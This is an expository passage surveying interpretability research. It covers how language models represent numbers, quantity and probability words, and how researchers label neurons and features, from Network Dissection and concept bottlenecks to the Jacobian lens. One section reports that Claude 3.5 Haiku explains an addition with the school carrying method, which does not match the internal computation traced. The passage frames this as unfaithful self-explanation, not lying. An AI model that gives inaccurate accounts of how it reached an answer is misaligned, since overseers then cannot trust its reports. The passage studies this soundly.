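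Researchers can read other scales from these activations besides the compressed one. When the team used a method that is given the true values and looks for the direction that best matches them, β rose to between 1.15 and 14.87, depending on the model. A linear probe trained on the numbers themselves can therefore miss the compression.

Length is another complication, because larger numbers take more tokens and the number of digits is roughly a logarithm of the value. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of matching length. In Pythia 2.8B, the letter strings had almost the same β as the numbers (0.53 against 0.54) and were nearly as well ordered, although the direction explained only half as much of the variance. Some of the compression in that model could therefore come from length alone. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*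 (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing the distances between pairs of numbers. The logarithm of the value accounts for 55 to 63% of the variation in those distances and the digit count for 8 to 15%, so most of the compression seems to come from the size of the numbers. That also fits the character-count curve, where precision falls as the count rises.

### The same numbers in different tasks

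A model's representation of a number also depends on how the sentence uses it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into short sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity (odd or even) and primality, and recorded the activation at the number in four models. But the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another across tasks. When they rotated and rescaled one task's numbers to fit another's, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers first.

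However, the directions changed from task to task. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra mathematical training, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. Even the directions for sentences about "the number after two" and "the number before four" overlapped by only about 40%. A label attached to a direction in one task may therefore fail in another, even though the numbers stay in the same order.

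Hu and colleagues also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers is almost perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees, while the direction separating primes from composites is at 68.8 degrees to the size direction. They take this as evidence that the model represents parity independently of size, but the choice of numbers may explain much of this result. Between 1 and 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so size cancels out of the difference between the groups. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the difference between them still includes size. A test on a range where odd and even numbers differed in average size would be more informative.

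### Adding 36 and 59

These studies mostly describe how the activations are arranged. To find out which categories the model uses, researchers have to follow a calculation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which dictionary features contribute to which others as the model produces a particular output.

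The graph contains two main paths, which run in parallel.

- **Rough size.** Some features respond to numbers in the neighborhood of 36 and others to numbers in the neighborhood of 59. They feed a feature for the combination "about 36 plus about 60", which in turn feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Other features respond to a first number that ends in 6 and a second that ends in 9. They feed a feature for exactly that combination, and this feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

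The researchers call the features in the middle of each path "lookup table features" because each one links a pair of inputs directly to a result, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

The model needs both paths to get 95. "Near 92" leaves a range of candidates, and "ends in 5" fits 85, 95, 105 and many more. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, and the next closest is 85, at 7 away. Both paths raise the score of 95, so the model answers 95. In this simple picture, the rough estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum to pick out the right number once the last digit is known.

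Editing the features supports the split. In companion work, the group suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same logic predicts 92. The account therefore predicts which digit will change more reliably than it predicts the new digit.

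Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that addition in three mid-sized models can be described as adding angles on clocks. On a period-10 clock, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. On a period-100 clock, the same addition ends at 342 degrees, the position for 95. The procedure has no step for carrying a one, because angles start over after a full turn.

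### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. The researchers had also traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the chat format hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

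Both accounts combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5, but they differ on the rest. The school method works out each column exactly and carries a 1 to the next, while the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum, which already includes any carrying. The stated categories are "ones", "tens" and "carry", and the internal categories are closer to "about 92" and "ends in 5".

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights in whatever way improved its predictions, which didn't have to produce the method it learned to describe.

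The mismatch is not evidence that the model is lying, because lying would require it to represent its real method and give a different one. The mismatch concerns an answer given in one go, so it doesn't show that models can never describe their own processing. If a model writes out a column addition digit by digit, the written digits become input for the next step, and "carried the 1" may then be a fairly accurate description of what happened. The evidence is also limited, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs come from a substitute model that only approximates the original.

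Even the researchers' own label for the last-digit feature was too narrow. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in academic citations, which a label based only on arithmetic prompts would miss. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers start from 1959, so the year of publication should be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

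### Six months after August

The shape of a representation doesn't always reveal how a model calculates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, where moving halfway around from August would also lead to February.

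The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. The researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months. When they did this at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they instead copied from the August question into an unrelated addition, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with the name of a month.

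Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the copied activations produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other, so at this stage the model has not yet grouped them as the same month. Feucht and colleagues also looked at questions the model gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of these interventions, the activations still yielded the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model could add the numbers but not convert the sum to the right month.

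To answer questions about months, the model uses the same periodic features as in ordinary addition, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on plain sums, then used them to edit the sum the model represents when it answers a month question. For "four months after March", changing the represented sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such edits generally worked for months, weekdays and hours, but they had to be ten times the natural size, so these features may not carry all of the information. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, does the adding in all the tasks.

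The researchers could still find the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer, and it appears for the answer several layers after the addition. But at layer 18 the model is using the category 14, which is not the number of any month, so it would be wrong to label the activation there "February."

### How far can a model count?

In the addition example, the model answered correctly but explained its answer incorrectly. When a model counts a long sequence, its answer can be less accurate than the count in its activations.

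In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The models had to reply with a single integer and couldn't use tools. Dai and Fan started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact count more than half the time. They estimate it by splitting the lengths at the point that best fits the replies, with one success rate above a half for the shorter lengths and another below a half for the longer ones. For example, a model that is right at every length up to 49 except 30, and nearly always wrong from 50 on, has a capacity of 49.

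The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on. Accuracy typically drops abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over about a tenth of the capacity. Newer models don't always do better. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reached only 156. Across the 77 models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, the median was the same either way. Dai and Fan suggest that a note such as "30 so far" helps little when the items are identical, because nothing ties the note to the thirtieth item.

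The table gives some of the capacities for different symbols and separators.

| Model | a, comma | aa, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, § |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 428 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 171 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 132 | 137 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
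| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 5 | 59 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Repeated runs of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences mean little, but large ones are harder to dismiss. To a person, a list of a's is the same length whether commas or section signs separate them, but changing the separator cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity from 370 to 42. This suggests the model isn't simply tracking the number of items. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (on a log scale), and differences between formats for only 6%.

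Past the limit, some wrong answers are round numbers that a model gives regardless of the true count, and others are off by a fixed amount, often 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and it made the same kind of error when the researchers asked for the answer in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When they asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. Getting the last digit right while losing a hundred resembles Haiku's addition, which handles the last digit and the size on separate paths. But Gemini reasons in text before it answers, so the error could equally have happened in that reasoning.

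### Counts that don't reach the answer

Dai and Fan also examined the activations of six open-weight models. Beyond a model's limit, the readings from a linear probe on an early layer still rose with sequence length, but more slowly than below the limit. In the last layer, the readings fell as the true count rose. So the early layer still holds some information about the length, but later layers no longer turn it into a correct answer.

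A similar gap appears in much shorter lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on counting lists of 3 to 15 common words. A probe on a late layer gave the correct count at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time. The model's own accuracy dropped to between 0 and 25% at some odd-numbered lengths. It tended to answer 12 for 11 words and 14 for 15 words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that small models gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Shown ten copies of a token separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8 and the 3B version always answered 14. With commas, the 3B version was right every time.

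When Dai and Fan edited the probe's direction at the end of the prompt, the answers hardly changed, even at lengths that the models count correctly. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle layers on, changed the answer in three of the six models. The count that affects the answer seems to be spread over the items, and the total at the end of the prompt is partly a by-product, so the models' errors are not simply failures to report a count they contain.

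### Words for quantities

People often state quantities in words instead of numbers. These words have no exact right answer, so the closest substitute is how people use them. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares the proportions for which people and models choose "a few", "some", "many" and "most". In most of the languages tested, people use the words in that order, from small proportions to large. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, follows the same order. GLM-4.6V, another reasoning model, rarely chooses "many" and uses "some" in its place. Models without a reasoning stage mostly don't follow the human order, and don't use "most" for larger proportions than "many". Molmo 2 in English is the one exception.

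Words like "few" and "a few" convey more than quantity. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantity words and images, notes that "a few people were at the party" directs attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" directs it to those who didn't, even though the number of guests could be the same. The study also cites earlier work in which language models agreed with people more closely on precise quantity words than on vague ones.

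### Words for chances

Probability words are easier to compare, because researchers can ask for a percentage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, then compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did for most of the expressions in between.

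The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because people tend to split into two groups, one taking the word to mean close to zero and the other about 50. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, close to the 100 expected of exact opposites, while people's add up to only 85. A patient who reads in a model's answer that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore assume a lower risk than the number the model attaches to the word.

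Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models translate consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and then separately asked what number the word means. A limited vocabulary makes some error unavoidable. If k words divide a 100-point scale evenly, each covers a range 100/k wide, and the numbers in that range are on average a quarter of its width, or 25/k, from its middle. GPT-5.5 returned 15 distinct values, so its lowest possible average error was about 1.7 points, and its actual average error was 4.5. Llama 3 8B's average error was 27.7, which is worse than the 25 it would have gotten by answering 50 every time.

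A model can also use a word differently from how it defines it. Suppose a model says "likely" means 75%, but 95% of the answers it marks as "likely" are correct, so in use the word means 95%. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this meaning in use. They converted models' hedges into confidence scores with a table of the numerical values people gave to 115 expressions, based on an average of 336 ratings each. The scores usually gave some indication of which answers were correct, but for GPT-4o on a set of school math problems they did worse than chance.

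The researchers then replaced the human values with ones fitted to each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted which of its answers were correct. Because rare expressions have little data, the method also pulls expressions with similar meanings toward similar values. With the fitted values, a model's hedges predicted its errors much better, about as well as methods that need many repeated answers to the same question.

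## How are a model's units matched to human concepts?

Each unit inside a network, such as a neuron or dictionary feature, has to be given a label, whereas a hedge such as "likely" is already a word, and researchers only had to work out what it means when a model uses it. Early methods picked labels from a fixed list of concepts, while newer ones let a language model write any label. The newer labels can describe concepts that aren't on a list, but they are harder to check because there is no longer a dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears.

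### Scoring neurons against a fixed list

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labeled the units of image-recognition networks. Each unit tests every location in an image for the same pattern and produces a map of how strongly it responds at each one. The researchers merged several existing datasets into one, called Broden, which records where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, textures and colors.

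For each unit, they kept only the locations with the strongest 0.5% of its activations across the whole dataset. They then compared this region with the region marked for every concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

An intersection-over-union (IoU) score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels and "water" covers 120, with 50 pixels in common. The IoU is 50 / (100 + 120 − 50), or about 0.29. The unit gets the label with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

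The 0.5% rule makes high scores impossible for common concepts, so that cutoff is less lenient than it looks. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a unit active only on sky could score at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. A unit scores lower for covering only part of a concept, even if it never responds to anything else.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. The researchers attribute the low acceptance in the first layer to Broden's list of concepts, which has too few colors and textures to describe most early units. They acknowledge that a unit can match a concept people would recognize and still score badly because Broden doesn't include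 the concept.

Researchers tested whether single units are the right things to label by randomly rotating the activations of a layer with 256 units. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In this network, single units therefore match human concepts far better than random directions do. This may not hold for the residual stream of a transformer.

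### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined concepts from a fixed list into logical formulas, searching for formulas that match a neuron better than any single concept. One formula they found is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table uses invented pixel counts to show how such a formula can raise the score of the unit above, which is active on 100 pixels.

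| Label | Pixels covered | Pixels shared with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 80 | 30 | 0.20 |
| water | 120 | 50 | 0.29 |
| water OR river | 200 | 80 | 0.36 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 110 | 75 | 0.56 |

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which gives about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three of them. That is too many to try one by one, so their search starts from the best single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

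Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this gain is automatic, because a longer formula replaces a shorter one only if it scores higher. But the longer formulas also corrected some misleading labels. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which scored 0.17, includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. A person would probably call this neuron a sports-field detector, which is much easier to remember than the formula.

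Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 neurons responded to a consistent visual pattern even though the words in their formulas had no obvious connection. One of these formulas is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images share vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, so the formula approximates the pattern using labels that Broden does have.

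They also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One neuron is active when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't, and it pushes the network toward "contradiction". In this network, the better a neuron matched its formula, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60, compared with +0.31 in the image network). Simple formulas about words best fit the neurons that rely on crude shortcuts, so a label may fit a neuron closely even though the category is a bad basis for the task.

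### Letting the user write the list

Both methods depend on people marking every concept in every image, which rules out most datasets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model instead. The model takes an image and any list of words the user writes, and assigns each pixel to the word that fits best. The search for formulas then works much as before. The search also covers weaker activations, which the researchers divide into five ranges for each neuron.

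On images that people had already annotated, the automatic regions worked about as well as the human ones, with an average IoU of 0.079 versus 0.070 for the strongest activations. The method is more useful when no suitable annotations exist, as with a network that identifies bird species. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested this network on annotated images of everyday scenes, some neurons got labels such as "pool table" and "car". Using bird photographs and a list suited to birds raised the IoU for the strongest activations from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 people, the labels' average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30 out of 5.

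The label still depends on how the regions were drawn. For the strongest activations, regions drawn by people and regions drawn automatically led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some differences are errors, such as calling a vertical tank an arcade machine. Others are different words for what is probably the same object, such as "cdplayer" and "videoplayer".

Users can also revise the list of concepts. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the original list didn't include them, so the neuron's label included "trade name" and "brand name". Adding the missing concepts changed the label and raised the IoU. A user can't force a wrong label this way, because the search ignores any concept that matches worse than the existing ones. But someone has to think of the missing concept, and the segmentation model has to be able to recognize it. La Rosa and Gilpin say that segmentation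 models still need to improve at recognizing visual patterns, which are very important for explaining neurons.

### Building the concepts into the model

Researchers can decide before training what each unit should mean, instead of labeling units afterward. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept on a list and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes one that grades knee x-rays and another that distinguishes 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. If the model gets the wing color wrong, a person can correct that score, and the predicted species may change.

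This seems to guarantee a faithful translation, since the answer depends only on named concepts. But a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use an example with two concepts, where the correct answer is "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose the model gives concept 1 these scores (the numbers are invented):

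- 0.9 when concept 1 is present
- 0.4 when only concept 2 is present
- 0.1 when neither is present

Rounding the score to yes or no always gives the correct value for concept 1. But the model can get the final answer from this one score by checking whether it is above 0.25, so the score labeled "concept 1" also contains information about concept 2.

This is called leakage, and Parisini and colleagues measure it as excess information. If each concept is independently present half the time, knowing whether concept 1 is present gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer. The score in the example gives 0.81 bits, enough to determine the answer, so 0.5 bits have leaked. When they trained a model on this task with little pressure to get the concepts right, its scores for concept 1 followed the final answer more closely than they followed concept 1.

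Leakage is a particular risk when the list of concepts is missing something the model needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. The model may learn to encode clues about spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change those clues, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

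*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a model has to decide whether a digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", but the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts is always "no", so these values can't help determine parity. The model's fractional scores for the two concepts still predict parity better than yes-or-no values do.

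Rounding the concept scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that accuracy then drops on tasks where the concepts are uninformative, as it should. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible if the scores are rounded and the two halves of the model are trained separately, but *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that it may occur whatever form the scores take.

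A low leakage score isn't enough to show that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by leakage, the extra information their concept scores carry about the answer. The standard design scored 0.052 and the leakiest 0.108. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Extracting concepts before naming them

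A list of concepts chosen in advance may leave out some that the network needs and include others that can't be detected from its input. For a skin-lesion task, language models have proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the concepts inside a trained network before naming them.

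The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. For each of the autoencoder's features, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 writes a short name for the feature, which can't be a class name. It then marks whether the named concept is present in each of up to 1,000 images. Finally, the researchers train a new layer to predict these marks from the original network's activations, and a simple classifier to predict the answer from the new layer's output.

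They regard each dictionary feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does, so they train a new layer on the named concepts instead of using the features directly as the bottleneck. This makes the layer's units fit their names more closely, but the explanations then describe the new classifier, which may not reach its answers the way the original network did.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes an earlier method that also extracts concepts first, but it works only with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The method from De Santis and colleagues can start from any image network.

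To compare methods fairly, they limit how many concepts an explanation uses. They count the fewest concepts needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to a decision. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the first three add up to 9.6, so the count is 3. The table shows accuracy when this count averages 5.

| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier method tested |
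|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

These results suggest that a network's own concepts make a better vocabulary than a list written in advance. But the vocabulary may not explain the whole gain, because the new method also gets its annotations from GPT-4.1, while the strongest competitor on birds and skin lesions uses a weaker image model.

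The researchers also replaced the concept names with random words and repeated the process on the bird images. With 3 to 5 concepts per decision, real names gave higher accuracy than random words. With 10 or more, the difference largely disappeared, which means that much of the accuracy came from leakage. Even with few words per decision, models built on random words were much more accurate than chance, so short explanations reduce leakage but don't eliminate it.

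### Labels written by a language model

For language models, the usual approach is to have another language model write a label for each dictionary feature instead of choosing one from a preset list of concepts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they choose 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where the feature is active, and note how strongly it is active on each one. Llama 3.1 70B then writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

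For example, the passages for one feature include "will return to", "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back". The label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

If the labeling model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, its description tends to be too narrow and to miss cases that activate the feature more weakly. Using passages from the full range of activation strengths produces a label that covers more cases but can be too vague to be useful.

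Researchers test a label by giving it to a language model along with new text and asking the model to predict where the feature is active. This test has three common versions.

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- In detection, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and it decides whether the marks are in the right places.

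Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

All three methods test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but not whether it describes the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B with no simple pattern in the text that activates it. When they activated it artificially, the model produced words related to reputation. They therefore propose also changing a feature and measuring whether its label matches the change in the model's output. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test, so a single type of label can't describe every feature well.

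### How reliable are the scores?

Early scores were poor. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the first large study of this kind, in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more on simulation. Dictionary features do better. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Its conclusion that most of its labels are faithful is too strong, because neither test checks whether the model uses the category.

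The scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder. For simulation scores in the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

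A score can agree with human ratings in one setup and still be too unstable to rank features in another, and averages may not show this instability. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew different passages from the same collection, the sets of ten features with the best detection scores overlapped about as much as random sets would. Fuzzing scores changed even when the researchers only reworded the labels, although fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study.

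The tests can also contain accidental clues. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features. Most of the active passages are 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

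Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks from the website's code, and the rule scores 0.880 under a more cautious assumption about their positions. There is also little sign that the language models used this shortcut. When Chen removed it by cutting passages at random places, one scoring model's estimates had a correlation of 0.331 with the true strengths using real labels, and 0.013 using labels shuffled between features. So the labels do carry information, but a score means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score on the same test.

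A bad score is also hard to interpret. *DECODE* (2026) points out that it can come from a dictionary feature with no clear meaning or from a bad description of a clear one. *Network Dissection* let researchers check a unit against regions that people had marked, but dictionary features have no such labels to check against.

### Why automatic labels miss the count

Features that count characters can be checked against a known answer, the number of characters since the last line break. To find such features in open models, Sinii and Balagansky averaged each dictionary feature's strength at every position in the line and picked the features whose averages varied most across positions. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B is strongest near 62 characters, and one in Gemma 2 9B is strongest near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the entire line.

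The automatic labels for these features often leave out the count, but the dictionaries did capture it. When Sinii and Balagansky kept only the part of the activations that lies along the selected features' directions, they got almost the same count curve as before in both models. The error came in when the labeling model described the features in words.

One reason is that the passage given to the labeling model may not include the line break. At about 4 characters per token, a position 62 characters into a line is roughly 15 tokens after the break. A 17-token passage centered on the active token includes only 8 tokens before it, or about 32 characters, so it would start mid-line. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token passages in which the active token can be anywhere, so the break would be included only about half the time. They expected their method to miss features that depend on longer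 stretches of text, and left these for later work.

Longer passages would help but wouldn't solve the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, which is enough to include a line break 62 characters earlier. But to find the pattern, the labeling model would still have to count the characters after the break in each passage and compare the totals. The text at that point could be part of an obituary, a recipe or a football report, so the marked words have nothing else in common, and the model may describe an accidental similarity instead.

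The scoring step can make this worse. Suppose the labeling model did write "about 62 characters after a line break". If the test passages don't include the break, the scoring model can't identify which passages fit, so the correct label would score close to chance. A vague label about common words in ordinary prose could score higher.

Sinii and Balagansky found the count because they already suspected it was there and plotted each feature against it. In that respect, they used the older approach of checking units against a concept chosen in advance. A labeling model that could write anything failed to identify these features, but checking them against a fixed list that included "characters since the last line break" would have worked.

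## What can be read through the model's own token vocabulary?

A language model's token vocabulary is a fixed list of labels that nobody has to write. The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row per token, which gives each token a score. Each row is a direction, so "spider" and "forty" each have one. If directions in the middle layers correspond to these, researchers can read activations there as words without training a dictionary or asking another model for labels.

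The simplest way to read an activation through the model's vocabulary is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced on the forum LessWrong in 2020. It applies the model's output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works fairly well late in the network, but earlier layers can represent the same content along different directions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to name the color of Mars without being given the planet's name, the logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before it shows "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers.

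*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the logit lens "often brittle". The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. This training makes it good at predicting the answer but poor at showing how the model gets there. On the Mars prompt, it shows "red" from just over a third of the way through the network, and "Mars" never ranks first.

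### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures the correction instead of training it. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here, the input is the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 passages of text and averaged them:

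J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the usual output step:

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the matrix with one row per token, and norm is the model's final rescaling. Sorting the scores ranks the tokens. The logit lens is the special case where J leaves the activation unchanged.

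An invented two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the token direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the one for "eight" is (0, 1), and the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers in an activation. The activation at a middle layer is (1, 3). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens scores "spider" 1 and "eight" 3, so it ranks "eight" first. The J-lens applies the average swap, which gives (3, 1), and correctly ranks "spider" first.

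Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that this is the direction in which a small change to the layer's activations raises the token's score most, averaged across contexts.

The claim that the lens shows what a model is "poised to verbalize" is based on the averaging. In a single prompt, an activation may raise a word's score for reasons specific to that prompt. Over a thousand passages and all later positions, these effects mostly average out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model produce the word if the occasion arises.

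In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that includes effects on later words can detect this. Nanda also explains why the J-lens doesn't skip ahead like the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to make predictions, so it includes whatever usually follows from the model representing basketball. The J-lens measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is too small to set off those further steps.

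### Swapping one word for another

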